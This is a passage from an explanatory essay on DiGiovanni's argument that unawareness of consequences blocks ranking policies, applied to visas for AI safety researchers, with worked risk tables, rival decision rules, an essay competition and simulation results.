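The illustrative model covers the effects of visas on speed, the American lead and safety research because people have written about those effects. A visa policy may also change existential risk in ways that nobody has imagined. This problem, called unawareness, also includes consequences that people know only in vague outline. "A rival government feels threatened", for example, could mean anything from an angry speech to a war.

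DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent extreme suffering from advanced AI, thinks our unawareness of possible consequences is so severe that we cannot rank acts by their total consequences. If he is right, widening the range for r is not enough, because the model may lack the terms that matter most.

### An argument with three premises

DiGiovanni's argument is about impartial reasons, which count the effects on everyone, however far away or far in the future they live. In the form he gave it in 2026, it runs roughly as follows:

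1. Normative premise: to justify preferring one act to another for its overall consequences, we need grounds to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all those consequences, would give it the higher expected value. It isn't enough that the act looks good by some rule of thumb.
2. Conceptual premise: if our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no grounds to expect this idealised self to rank the first act above the second, below it or level with it.
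3. Empirical premise: our understanding of the consequences of any two acts is in fact that coarse, if only because of unawareness.

It follows that nobody has impartial grounds for preferring any act to any other. Mogensen argued only that one seemingly easy comparison between two charities might fail. DiGiovanni's conclusion applies to every pair of acts, including admitting safety researchers and keeping them out. It doesn't rule out other reasons for acting, such as honesty and compassion.

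The conceptual premise rules out both precise expected values and vaguer best guesses. Whether to rule these out is also disputed for r. The other two premises depend more on unawareness itself.

### Expected value when some outcomes are missing

DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, describes a version of expected value that allows for missing and vague outcomes. He calls it unawareness-inclusive expected value, and one calculates it in four steps:

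1. List the possible futures one can describe, such as "AI with aims of its own takes over" or "relatively benevolent humans take over with the help of obedient AI". Then add a catch-all hypothesis, which stands for every possibility not on the list.
2. Divide each item into more specific versions. An AI that takes over might turn everything within its reach into paperclips, or it might leave humans 1 percent of it.
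3. Give each version a value. Then, instead of one set of probabilities for the versions, use every set that seems reasonable. One might give the paperclip version 80 percent and the other version 20 percent, and another might do the reverse.
4. Work out the expected value of the act on each set of probabilities.

Suppose, for illustration, that the paperclip version is worth 0 and the other is worth 1. The expected value of an AI takeover is then 0.2 under the first set of probabilities and 0.8 under the second. DiGiovanni keeps both expected values and compares acts by the maximality rule.

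He admits that the specific versions and their values are also arbitrary, but he regards the model as the least bad way to represent a vague state of mind.

Replacing the catch-all with categories that cover every possible future only moves the unknown possibilities inside those categories. Ten yes-or-no questions about the future produce 1,024 categories, and twenty produce more than a million. Nobody can estimate probabilities for that many, so the categories have to stay few and broad. For example, "America has a long lead and a careful government" covers both worlds in which the government's caution works and worlds in which it drives the leading companies abroad.

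### Why the known effects may be a biased sample

People do not discover considerations at random. DiGiovanni suggests that people who want to act may think more readily of benefits, and people who fear blame, of dangers. Most people also pick up ideas from whatever their friends and favourite writers discuss.

Suppose a policy has 20 equally large effects on existential risk, of which 8 lower it and 12 raise it. If its supporters discover 6 of the good effects and only 3 of the bad ones, a harmful policy will look clearly beneficial to them. Opponents of a good policy could just as easily make the opposite mistake.

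Fairly few people have written about visas and existential risk, and many of them know American AI companies well. They would probably notice an effect on those companies sooner than an effect on politics in India, where many of the migrant researchers come from.

Discovering a consequence should also change our view of what is still undiscovered, but it's hard to say by how much. If someone finds a new way for visas to do harm, there may be many more like it, or the search may be nearly complete. To tell which, we would need to know how likely we were to make this discovery in each case, and DiGiovanni sees no source for such figures.

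Past surprises give some idea of the consequences we may still be missing. Greaves and MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the distant future. They might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, and overlooked the benefits of science. In *AMA*, an online question session with DiGiovanni in July 2026, one participant added the example of alchemists who developed gunpowder while looking for a way to live forever.

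Another participant found the recent examples less convincing. DiGiovanni had pointed out that early warnings about AI may have backfired by attracting people who then founded AI companies. The participant remembered hearing this objection in 2015, and noted that Bostrom had named this type of danger in 2011. If so, the people who gave the warnings made the ordinary error of misjudging the size of a danger they knew about. The participant added that effective altruists had found few new considerations since 2016 and had mostly refined the ones they already had.

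DiGiovanni replied that people may have known of the danger only in outline. He thinks they gave it too little weight because they could not picture the steps that would lead to it.

The debate on skilled migration gives some support to each side. In 2017, *Strategic High Skill Immigration* listed faster development, arms races, spies and a possible dictator, and those considerations still dominate the debate. It also raised the general concern that research results would leak abroad, but a more specific kind of leak has since appeared, as Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones. This requires no spy or returning migrant, and it reduces the lead that extra researchers can give America. Someone who was worried about leaks in general in 2017 could easily have underestimated this one.

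### Two ways for a good intention to fail

DiGiovanni sorts the possible failures with two tests, which he credits to Anni Leskelä. An act has outcome robustness if its intended result would clearly be an improvement. It has implementation robustness if it clearly makes that result more likely, without side effects that might outweigh the gain.

He applies both tests to a research programme on AI control, which is work on preventing AI systems from doing harm even if they do not share their developers' aims. In his model, civilisation soon settles permanently into one of several futures, and the programme changes the probability of each. He acknowledges that he made up the numbers, and argues that nobody has grounds for narrower estimates.

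Two of the cases differ only in the value of a future under relatively benevolent humans, which is 2.0 in the first and 0.2 in the second. A positive total is good here, whereas in the illustrative model it means added risk, measured in basis points.

| Who controls the future | Change in probability | Value in case 1 | Product | Value in case 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that has taken power from humans | −0.020 | 0.7 | −0.0140 | 0.7 | −0.0140 |
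| Relatively benevolent humans | +0.010 | 2.0 | +0.0200 | 0.2 | +0.0020 |
| Relatively malevolent humans | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.0002 | −0.2 | −0.0002 |
| Anyone or anything else | +0.009 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | | **+0.0058** | | **−0.0122** |

In both cases, the programme lowers the chance of an AI takeover by two percentage points. Whether that is good depends on what the benevolent humans would do with the future. DiGiovanni thinks a future under their control might be worth less than one would hope, because they might fix their values permanently after too little reflection or cooperate badly with other civilisations, and the AI might do better at both.

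Most people will find values of 0.2 for benevolent humans and 0.7 for a hostile AI very strange. But DiGiovanni's argument requires only that a reasonable person can't rule them out.

The pair also shows how the two tests interact. The total is zero when the benevolent future is worth 1.42, about twice the AI future's 0.7. If the benevolent future were worth 1.0, human control would be better than AI control, but the programme would still do harm, because only half of the probability it takes from the AI goes to benevolent humans and almost all of the rest goes to futures worth nothing. If all of it went to benevolent humans, their future would only have to be worth more than 0.7.

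Another of DiGiovanni's pairs isolates this problem. In both cases, the programme lowers the chance of an AI takeover by 0.2 percentage points. The total is +0.0010 if all of that probability goes to benevolent humans, but −0.0003 if four fifths of it goes to other, slightly bad futures.

### Do visas for safety researchers pass?

Part of DiGiovanni's worry about outcomes has no bearing on whether a policy raises or lowers existential risk, because that doesn't depend on what one thinks of the future humanity would go on to build. A permanent dictatorship also already counts as an existential catastrophe, so the risk includes some of the worst human futures. A government that wants to survive the century with its country's prospects intact can ignore the comparison with alien civilisations, but someone who supports the policy for the sake of everyone who will ever live has to consider it.

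Outcome robustness also matters for the means by which a policy is supposed to lower risk. In the illustrative model, the number of months a policy adds to the American lead, l, is a question of implementation, and the value of each month, r, is a question of outcome. The broad policy fails the outcome test if reasonable estimates of r include numbers near zero or below, because a longer lead might then not be an improvement.

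The targeted policy's effect depends much less on the lead and much more on q, the benefit of the extra safety research. At r = 1, the policy lowers risk by 0.7 basis points if q is 1 and raises it if q is below 0.3.

If most of the newcomers took jobs that other safety researchers would have filled, the policy would add less to both safety and the speed of AI development, so its net effect would shrink towards zero but not reverse. The danger is that the safety benefit disappears while the extra speed remains. For example, companies might adopt the newcomers' methods, feel reassured and drop other precautions that had worked better.

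Nobody has to name such a mechanism for it to matter. Let u be the average effect, in basis points, of all the consequences that are missing from the model. A positive u means extra risk. With r and q both at 1, the change in risk is u − 0.7:

- If reasonable estimates of u run from −0.5 to +0.5, the targeted policy lowers risk by between 0.2 and 1.2 basis points. The maximality rule still prefers it to no change.
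- If they run from −1 to +1, the result lies anywhere between 1.7 basis points less risk and 0.3 more. The rule then prefers neither.

So the verdict depends on whether u could reasonably exceed 0.7. That would be a large surprise for such a small policy, since the known harm from speed is only 0.4. But 0.7 is less than the benefit people expect from the safety research, and a single neglected danger could add that much. A 10 percent chance of 7 basis points of extra risk would be enough, if no equally important benefit had also been overlooked.

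The current rules also have unknown consequences. Since u measures the difference between the two, a government cannot set it to zero by doing nothing.

DiGiovanni also points out that an act can lose its clear sign by preventing someone else's act, even one whose sign was unclear. Suppose Congress has an 80 percent chance of passing the broad policy, but will drop it if the targeted policy passes first. At r = 5, the broad policy lowers risk by 1.5 basis points, so the expected reduction without the targeted policy is 1.2 basis points. The targeted policy lowers risk by only 1.1, so passing it would leave risk slightly higher than if it had not passed. At r = 1, blocking the broad policy would be an extra benefit. The problem disappears if Congress was unlikely to pass the broad policy anyway, which seems more realistic in the present climate.

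### The reply that unknown effects cancel out

Many people would set u to zero. They argue that if we have no idea which consequences we have missed, those consequences are as likely to help as to harm, like the effects of delaying a stranger by a few seconds.

DiGiovanni answers that we do have some idea of what these consequences might be. People have already discovered many considerations about AI, and each discovery is evidence about what else there may be and who has been looking for it. This evidence points in different directions, and he sees no reason for it to balance exactly. He adds that the next discovery would upset any balance we assumed.

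That last point is weaker than the rest. A commenter on *Announcing Cluelessness Critiques Competition* replied that people should change their estimates when they learn something, and can treat what is still unknown as zero until then. A coin landing heads doesn't show that 50 percent was the wrong credence before the toss. Similarly, if we expect to revise an estimate but can't say in which direction, that is no objection to the estimate we have now.

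A question in *AMA*, posted on behalf of the AI model Claude, raised the same issue using Joyce's urn, where every coin biased one way has a partner biased the other way. DiGiovanni agrees that the credence should be one half for the urn. The question was why the catch-all should be treated differently, unless someone can name a reason for leaning to one side. DiGiovanni replied that we can have general reasons to expect an imbalance, such as the biases in how people discover things, without being able to name any of the undiscovered effects.

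This seems right, but it does not settle how wide the range for u should be. If we knew only that the search was biased, and had no evidence about the direction, the symmetry would hold again. DiGiovanni's case depends on our having conflicting evidence about the direction that nobody can weigh. Even then, as the follow-up question suggested, the range might be no wider than the difference those biases could plausibly make. For the targeted policy, the sign would stay the same across a range of half a basis point on each side, but not across a range of one basis point. The general arguments about bias do not establish which range to use.

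### Extrapolating from what we know

A more modest reply is to treat the known effects as weak evidence about the unknown ones. If most of the considerations people have found favour granting visas to safety researchers, perhaps most of the others do too. Even if we suspect that our sample is biased, we shouldn't change our best estimate unless we know the direction of the bias.

DiGiovanni thinks this makes the same mistake as assuming that the unknown effects cancel. Not knowing the direction of a bias is no reason to think it averages zero. He has a similar answer to people who point to strategies that worked in the past. Someone in 1800 who promoted peace and careful thought would probably have helped the next two centuries, but ordinary human politics and economics shaped those centuries. He doubts we can assume the same strategies will work when superintelligent systems and the settlement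 of space affect the result.

That objection is stronger for some parts of the migration model than for others. Economists have records on how many researchers come, whom they replace and what their employers do next, so extrapolation seems reasonable there. It seems less reasonable for r, which depends on how a government would behave with a lead in superintelligence.

Lewis's evidence from political forecasting raises the same issue. Forecasters beat chance on unprecedented events without listing every possible cause. DiGiovanni accepts this but thinks it shows less than it seems to, because elections and wars surprise people with new combinations of familiar forces, while advanced AI may bring forces that nobody has seen at work. He also notes that forecasters with excellent records have disagreed about AI risk by several orders of magnitude, even after long debate.

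Comparing two policies is also harder than predicting one event. The targeted policy's effect of 0.7 basis points is less than a hundredth of one percentage point, and nobody has tested forecasters on differences that small. They could compare the policies without knowing the total risk that precisely, because most errors would be the same with or without the visas and would cancel out. But they would still need a reliable estimate of the difference, and unforeseen effects make that estimate less reliable.

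DiGiovanni said in *AMA* that enough information and good enough theories could in principle end cluelessness, though the standard looks very high. Much better forecasts of the next few years, perhaps made with the help of AI, might not meet it, because he sees no reason to expect forecasting skill to carry over to the far future. He guessed that people are becoming slightly less clueless, since watching AI develop helps them reason about what comes next.

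### Does the argument ask for too much?

Several entrants in the competition on his work objected that the normative premise sets an impossible standard. An idealised self might be able to predict a coin toss from the movement of the hand. We can't, but it still makes sense for us to act on a credence of 50 percent. On their view, our choices shouldn't have to wait for the opinion of someone who knows so much more.

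DiGiovanni responded to such objections in a set of clarifications after the competition. Under his standard, we need only form a rough expectation of what our idealised self would conclude, weighting the possible conclusions by their plausibility. We don't need to know the conclusion itself. If we have exactly as much reason to think this self would value an act at +5 as at −5, and the same holds for every other number, we should expect a value of zero. His standard therefore does not rule out betting on a coin toss.

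DiGiovanni also clarifies what he means by having no reason to prefer an act. Someone who wants to admit a safety researcher has a good reason, which is that the researcher may make AI safer. DiGiovanni denies only that the balance of all the reasons favours admission. Pointing out a benefit is therefore not enough to refute him, and pointing out a possible harm would not be enough to establish his view. He says he relies on positive arguments that the missing reasons are weighty on both sides, rather than on the mere possibility that they exist.

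Some critics compare his position with radical scepticism. *The Cluelessness Horizon Argument*, one of the published entries, starts from the puzzle of why we may expect the future to resemble the past. It answers that we have to bet on an orderly world, because in a disorderly one we could know nothing anyway. Similarly, it argues, we can't base a choice on effects we can't estimate, so only the effects we can estimate can supply reasons.

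This works best for effects about which we have no information. DiGiovanni replied that he is concerned instead with effects we can partly foresee, and about which we have conflicting evidence. One example is whether new visas would alarm the Chinese government. There is evidence on both sides, but it's very hard to say how much the effect should count. There may be other reasons to set it aside when making a choice, but we can't do so on the grounds that we know nothing about it.

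The argument might also apply too widely, because people never fully understand the consequences of anything. A minister who reforms a school system also works with vague categories and overlooks things, but we don't usually conclude that the minister has no grounds for choosing. DiGiovanni accepts that the difference is one of degree. In his view, two options become incomparable when the verdict depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing detail. He thinks this doesn't happen with small, familiar problems, such as whether to eat a sandwich, but does happen when the aim is to promote the good of everyone who will ever live. By that test, a minister who cares only about the pupils may well have grounds for choosing.

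This concession makes his position more plausible but the sweeping conclusion harder to defend. If the conclusion depends on how coarse our understanding is, our understanding could be too coarse to compare one pair of policies and good enough to compare another. DiGiovanni works through one example in detail and expects the result to generalise, because the same two problems, the catch-all and the vagueness of the known futures, affect every act. They may not affect every act equally, though. A small visa programme's effect on existential risk over the next few decades is narrower than its effect on everyone who will ever live, but it is still uncertain enough that nobody has shown u to be small.

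### A competition to refute it

In the summer of 2026 the grant-maker Macroscopic Ventures funded an essay competition on the argument. PhilEvents' *CFP* lists prizes of $2,500, $1,500 and $1,000 for the best three essays, and a prize of up to $50,000 for a decisive critique or a truly original solution. Entries could be up to about 5,000 words long and were due by 14 August.

The organisers received 76 essays and published a selection. In the *Cluelessness Critiques Week discussion thread*, an organiser explained that some of the rest were AI-generated and too unreadable to interest the forum's audience. The judges gave first prize to one essay and joint second prizes of $1,500 to two others. They saw some promise in the winners' approaches but said their minds had not changed significantly. They did not award the $50,000, which remains on offer.

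The three judges were DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Mogensen. DiGiovanni credits Clifton, the grants director at Macroscopic Ventures, with the main points about the catch-all and about vague hypotheses. Mogensen had no part in DiGiovanni's series but had defended a related conclusion in *Maximal cluelessness*. A commenter on *Announcing Cluelessness Critiques Competition* asked whether this choice of judges might distort the judging. The organiser agreed that it "isn't ideal" and said that attempts to recruit other experts had failed. One winner entered under a pseudonym because he had dealt with all three judges before and thought blind review would be fairer.

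Three people who already found cluelessness persuasive still do, which is weak evidence that the argument is sound. They were probably the hardest people to convince, and they had thought about the likely objections for longer than most entrants. The result does suggest that there is no short and obvious refutation, since 76 people had a financial reason to look for one.

The competition tested some premises better than others. DiGiovanni had told entrants that he expected the most useful criticism to concern the normative premise and the case against best guesses. The three winning essays all deal with how to choose when probabilities are imprecise. None of them won by showing that people understand the consequences of some real policy well enough to rank it, which a defender of visas for safety researchers would need to show.

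## Choose between policies while still counting the long-run effects

A government must have some visa rules even if nobody can narrow the range of reasonable estimates. Suppose again that the average value of r, the basis points of existential risk that each extra month of American lead removes, could be anywhere from 1 to 5, and that the illustrative model omits nothing important. The maximality rule then excludes leaving policy unchanged but permits both new policies. A government that adopts this rule and no further one must choose between them on other grounds, such as the economic benefits of admitting more engineers.

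Other rules narrow the choice further and still count every long-run effect.

### Guard against the worst case or the largest regret

Under the worst-case rule, a government judges each option by the belief in the range that is least favourable to it, then picks the option that does best. Under the minimax-regret rule, the government picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret at a given r is how much worse it does than the best option at that r.

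The targeted policy is best at r = 1, where it changes risk by −0.7 basis points. The broad policy's regret there is 0.5 − (−0.7) = 1.2, and the regret of no change is 0.7. At r = 5 the broad policy is best, at −1.5, so the targeted policy's regret is −1.1 − (−1.5) = 0.4 and the regret of no change is 1.5. Only the ends of the range need checking, because every effect in the model changes at a steady rate as r rises.

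| Option | Risk at r = 1 | Risk at r = 5 | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad policy | +0.5 | −1.5 | +0.5 | 1.2 |
| Targeted policy | −0.7 | −1.1 | −0.7 | 0.4 |
| No change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

Both rules select the targeted policy. If the government cannot restrict visas to safety researchers, the rules give different results. The worst-case rule favours no change, whose worst case is 0 basis points of added risk, against 0.5 for the broad policy. The minimax-regret rule favours the broad policy, because wrongly adopting it would raise risk by at most 0.5 basis points, while wrongly rejecting it could leave risk 1.5 basis points higher than it would otherwise be.

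Under the worst-case rule, only the most pessimistic belief counts. If the range for r began at 1.9, the broad policy could raise risk by at most 0.05 basis points and might lower it by 1.5, but the rule would still rank it below no change. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, object that an extreme belief should not settle a decision while all the moderate ones are ignored.

Like maximality, the worst-case rule can lead a government to turn down a certain gain. Adam Elga raises this objection to a wide range of decision rules in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. For example, the broad policy and the safety review that would offset its effects on speed and the lead each have a worst case of +0.5. A ministry that considered them separately would reject both, although together they are sure to lower risk.

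Minimax regret has a different cost, which is that an option nobody adopts can change the choice between the others. Suppose someone proposes a programme twice as large as the broad policy, with twice the effect. It changes risk by 2 − r, which runs from +1 to −3. The largest regrets become:

- **Doubled programme:** 1.7, at r = 1
- **Broad policy:** 1.5, at r = 5
- **Targeted policy:** 1.9, at r = 5
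- **No change:** 3, at r = 5

The rule now picks the broad policy over the targeted one, although neither has changed. In a legislature, a lobby could exploit this by improving its favourite's chances with a more extreme proposal that it never expected to pass.

### Rule out options that are never best

Elliott Thornley, a winner of the competition on cluelessness, accepts imprecise credences and tries to show that they give more guidance than people assume. In the main example of Thornley's *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (2026), someone can save one life for certain or make one of two bets on a claim they are completely clueless about. One bet saves 100 lives if the claim is true, and the other saves 100 if it is false. Reasonable credences in the claim run from below 1 percent to above 99 percent.

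The first bet saves less than one life in expectation at the bottom of that range, and the second saves less than one at the top, so maximality permits saving the one life instead. But saving one life isn't the best choice at any credence. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the bets does better, because it saves 50 lives in expectation whatever the credence.

The example illustrates a general theorem. If an option is not best on any belief in the representor, some random mixture of the other options beats it on every belief in the representor. The theorem requires a finite list of options and a representor that includes its boundary and every average of its members, as the range from 1 to 5 does.

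Suppose the government is also considering a mid-sized programme that changes risk by 0.35 − 0.3r. An even coin toss between the broad and targeted policies changes expected risk by the average of 1 − 0.5r and −0.6 − 0.1r, which is 0.2 − 0.3r:

| Option | r = 1 | r = 3 | r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad policy | +0.50 | −0.50 | −1.50 |
| Targeted policy | −0.70 | −0.90 | −1.10 |
| Mid-sized programme | +0.05 | −0.55 | −1.15 |
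| Coin toss between broad and targeted | −0.10 | −0.70 | −1.30 |

If tossing the coin is not an option, maximality permits the mid-sized programme, because it is better than the broad policy when r is below 3.25 and better than the targeted policy when r is above 4.75. Adding the coin toss as an option rules the programme out, because the toss leaves risk 0.15 basis points lower than the programme does at every r.

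Thornley advises avoiding options that are never best and choosing one that is the sole best option on at least one reasonable belief. He does not advise tossing the coin. Both new policies qualify, because the targeted one is the sole best option when r is below 4 and the broad one is when r is above 4. To choose between them, he would generally use the number he would give if forced to name one.

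Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, raised three objections. The first is that being best on one reasonable belief is only weak support for an option. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be the best thing a researcher can do on one reasonable belief, but terrible on another that favours leaving to campaign for a pause. Clifton would not let such weak support override common-sense morality. Thornley replied that it need not, because his rule covers only the reasons that come from consequences, and people can weigh other moral considerations against them.

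Clifton also doubts that anyone can tell which real options are never best, because there are so many possible policies. Thornley had proposed a test, arguing that a $5 donation to Make-A-Wish is never best because no amount of reflection could show that it does more good than both a $4.99 and a $5.01 donation. A commenter pointed out that an option can fail this test and still tie for best, and Thornley conceded that the test does not rule out any options.

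The broad policy shows the problem. Suppose a government can issue any number of extra visas but must open them to all AI researchers, and that the effect on risk is proportional to the number issued. At r = 2 every quota leaves risk unchanged, so a quota of 10,000 ties for best even though nobody could explain why it should be 10,000 rather than 10,001. Thornley now asks instead whether reflection could directly lead someone to rank an option first or joint first among all their options. He admits that this question is much harder to answer.

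The third objection is that the government would prefer tossing the coin to the mid-sized programme, but would not prefer either result once the coin had landed. This is because maximality ranks neither the broad nor the targeted policy above the mid-sized programme. Clifton finds it odd that anyone should have to prefer a gamble to an option if, once they know the outcome, they will not regret either accepting or refusing the gamble. Thornley agrees that this is counterintuitive but says that avoiding it means giving up a principle that is hard to deny, such as preferring whatever is better on every reasonable belief.

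For visas, a government may be able to avoid the coin toss. If effects are proportional to size, running both policies at half size also changes risk by 0.2 − 0.3r. Because this is an ordinary policy rather than a lottery, maximality alone then excludes the mid-sized programme. Thornley's argument is most useful here as a warning that a compromise programme can look safe because it is never the worst option, even though a different combination of the same measures would be better whatever the value of r.

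Thornley's rule still has significant drawbacks. It excludes few options when beliefs vary widely, and it allows a government to choose the broad policy based on a guess that r is 4.1 while ignoring how badly that policy does if r is 1.

### Let preferences come in degrees

Magnus Vinding, another of the winners, rejects maximality instead. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026) mainly objects that the rule recognises only a full preference or none. For example, a group of beings might face torture for life unless someone acts. On the most hopeful belief, the act prevents all the torture, and on the least hopeful, it adds a nanosecond. Maximality permits doing nothing. If slight new evidence then replaced the added nanosecond with a tiny benefit, maximality would require acting.

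Vinding suggests that one option can be better than another to some degree. If it is better on every reasonable belief, the preference is full, or 1. Otherwise one takes the range of expected values for each option and calculates:

degree of preference = difference between the midpoints ÷ sum of the half-widths

The half-width is the distance from the midpoint to either end. Measured as a reduction in risk, the illustrative options have these values:

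- **Broad policy:** from −0.5 to 1.5, so the midpoint is 0.5 and the half-width is 1
- **Targeted policy:** from 0.7 to 1.1, so the midpoint is 0.9 and the half-width is 0.2
- **No change:** exactly 0

The preference for the broad policy over no change is 0.5 ÷ 1 = 0.5. The preference for the targeted policy over the broad one is 0.4 ÷ 1.2, or about 0.33, and the targeted policy is fully preferred to no change. These figures measure how far one option's range lies above the other's, relative to how wide the ranges are, and should not be read as probabilities.

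A small change in the range for r changes Vinding's degree of preference only slightly. Starting the range at 1.9 instead of 2.1 lowers the degree of preference from 1 to about 0.94, though the same change alters the result for the broad policy under maximality.

The same is true of consequences nobody has thought of. If they could add or remove 1 basis point, maximality no longer ranks the targeted policy above no change at r = 1, but Vinding's formula still gives it a preference of 0.7. If they could add or remove 2 basis points, the preference falls to 0.35, which still favours the policy.

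This is attractive, but in the illustrative model it amounts to picking a best guess for r. Because every effect changes steadily with r, the midpoint of a policy's range is its effect at r = 3, so the formula ranks policies as if r were certain to be 3. If r ranged from −1 to 4 instead, the midpoint would be 1.5, and the formula would switch from favoring the broad policy to favoring no change. The ranking therefore depends on where the ends of the range are set. Vinding grants that midpoints are somewhat arbitrary, but says that maximality is more so and that better formulas may exist.

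One judge found a technical flaw. Adding the same background event to both options can reverse the ranking. Vinding accepts this and gives an example with four beliefs, where higher values are better:

| | Belief 1 | Belief 2 | Belief 3 | Belief 4 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 to 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 to 0 |
| Background event | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 to 1 |
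| A with the event | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 to 0 |
| B with the event | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 to 1 |

The formula ranks A above B before the event is included and B above A afterwards, even though the event is the same under both. Vinding replies that the comparison is about total outcomes, which the background does affect, and that these reversals happen only where maximality gives no ranking. That defence is hard to accept for public policy. If an election in a third country will go the same way whatever a government does about visas, counting it should not change which visa policy looks better. The illustrative policies avoid this problem only because everything in the model depends on r alone and changes with it at a steady rate.

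DiGiovanni objects to the inputs. When he tries to weigh all of an act's consequences, he sees no reason to think the best end of the range is further from zero than the worst end. If both ends are that vague, the degree of preference is vague too. Vinding answers that the evidence for the best strategies is stronger than the evidence against them, and that the zone where no comparison is possible would at least be narrower than under maximality. That may be right for r, which has some bounds, but it is less convincing for effects nobody has thought of.

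Another judge asked what a degree of preference is for, since choosing between A and B seems to be a yes-or-no question. A government with a preference of 0.5 for the broad policy must still decide whether that is enough to change the law, and the formula has no threshold for deciding.

### Ask for a good enough result on most beliefs

Engineers and policy analysts face a similar problem when they plan dams or climate policy and nobody can estimate how likely different futures are. Many of them recommend robust satisficing, choosing the option that gives an acceptable result across the widest range of plausible assumptions, even if another option might do better on some of them. Mogensen, who elsewhere defends maximality as plausible, examines this approach with the philosopher David Thorstad.

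Mogensen and Thorstad focus on a method from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In one of their examples, analysts compared carbon taxes, subsidies for clean technology, and both together. They ran a computer model of an economy with 1,611 sets of values for the uncertain figures and looked for the policy that never fell far behind the best. Combining taxes and subsidies did better than taxes alone if buyers had varied tastes and the new technologies became cheaper or better understood with use.

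The approach resembles an election in which each reasonable belief counts as one vote. Choosing the option that is best under the most beliefs is like plurality voting, and robust satisficing is like approval voting, where people may vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Suppose 60 percent of voters favour a mix of taxes and subsidies and 40 percent favour taxes alone. The mix wins, but if someone offers two versions of it and its supporters split evenly, taxes win with 40 percent against 30 percent for each version. Approval voting avoids this because supporters of one version can also approve the other. This matters for visas because officials can divide any programme into as many versions as they like.

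Everything then depends on what counts as acceptable. If each value of r from 1 to 5 has equal weight, the illustrative options pass on these shares of the range:

| Result the government requires | Broad policy | Targeted policy | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No increase in risk | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| At least 0.5 basis points less risk | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| At least 1.2 basis points less risk | 15% | 0% | 0% |

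If a government only wants to avoid harm, the targeted policy and no change are equally acceptable, and it needs a second test to see that the targeted policy is better at every r. A government with a moderate requirement would clearly choose the targeted policy, but one with a demanding requirement would choose the broad policy, because no other option could meet that requirement.

The table also depends on treating every value of r as equally important. That looks very much like giving each value the same probability, which would produce a single best guess of 3, and the method was supposed to avoid single best guesses. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that, on one view of imprecise credences, no single member of a representor is the true one, so the weights are not probabilities of being right. They aren't sure this will persuade people, and they think the difficulty is harder to avoid when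 the weights apply to possible states of the world, because exactly one of those is actual.

Many analysts set the threshold by regret, accepting a policy if it does nearly as well as the best alternative. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed threshold, partly because a policy's regret depends on which other options are considered. They add that an outcome can be catastrophic even when nothing could have prevented it. Runaway climate change that made the planet uninhabitable would still be a catastrophe if every available policy led to it.

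However, a fixed limit on total existential risk would be of little use in choosing a visa policy. If the limit were 10 percent, a policy that shifts risk by a basis point or two would almost never move the total across it, so all three options would pass or fail together. The government would have to set a threshold for the policy's own effect on risk, as in the table. That threshold is more arbitrary, but it stays the same when someone adds an option, because each policy is still compared with the current rules.

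The rule applies differently to a government and a philanthropist. A donor with a fixed budget usually wants the most expected good for the money, can drop a project at will, and doesn't need to convince anyone else. A government sets one rule for people whose estimates of r differ, and it must answer for the result if things go badly. To follow robust satisficing, it would state in advance what result it considers acceptable, publish the range of estimates it tested, and explain which estimates would make the policy fail. It would also give up the 0.4 basis points by which the broad policy is better at r = 5. Mogensen and Thorstad caution that nobody has evidence that the method produces better long-run results, because those results have not happened yet.

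### What happened to simulated agents

Some defenders of best guesses say that people who act on them do better than people who suspend judgement. *The Learning Trap* (2026) tests this with computer simulations. The AI model Claude Fable 5 designed the simulations and wrote the essay. Dan Pandori, who entered the essay in the competition, reproduced the results.

In the first simulation, agents choose between ten projects and a safe option worth zero. The projects' true values are random, so about half are harmful. An agent that tries a project sees a noisy measure of its value. Each run lasts 500 steps, and there are 300 runs. The agents differ in how they handle uncertainty:

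- One has precise credences and acts on them, exploring projects that may turn out well.
- One has a range of credences and stays with the safe option until a project looks good even on its most pessimistic belief.
- One has the same range but picks at random among all the options that maximality permits.

The agent with precise credences earned 661 on average and the random picker earned 670, a difference well within chance. The cautious agent earned nothing because it never tried a project. Its range of beliefs was wide at the start, and it never collected the evidence that would have narrowed it. The random picker began with eleven permissible options and had fewer than two left, on average, after 100 steps.

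So suspending judgement barely worsened the outcome in this setting, but treating the lack of a ranking as a reason to do nothing made it much worse.

The second simulation removes the feedback. Agents choose once between two acts with equal and opposite values and never learn the result. Over 200,000 trials, acting on a best guess and tossing a coin both earned an average of 0.001, which is indistinguishable from zero. The essay concedes that DiGiovanni is right about choices like this.

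The third compares staying in a familiar field, worth 1 per step, with trying an unfamiliar one. The new field may be worth 2 per step, or it may do harm worth 50 steps of the familiar field, after which the agent returns to the familiar one. Over T steps, exploring gains T if the new field is good and loses 51 if it is bad, counting the wasted step. Exploring is better when the chance of a good field exceeds 51 ÷ (T + 51). This threshold is 84 percent over 10 steps, 34 percent over 100 and 9 percent over 500. Someone whose credence in a good field runs from 15 to 90 percent can't rank the two plans over 100 steps, but over 500 steps exploring is better across the whole range, so even maximality recommends it.

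DiGiovanni made three objections. First, he has said that impartial reasons favour neither action nor inaction, never that people should default to inaction. Second, discovering some new considerations is much easier than discovering all those that determine whether an act does more good than harm. Third, nobody knows how many steps there are, and if T might be 100 or 500, the comparison is uncertain again. Pandori accepted the first point and treated the other two as a disagreement about how much people can learn.

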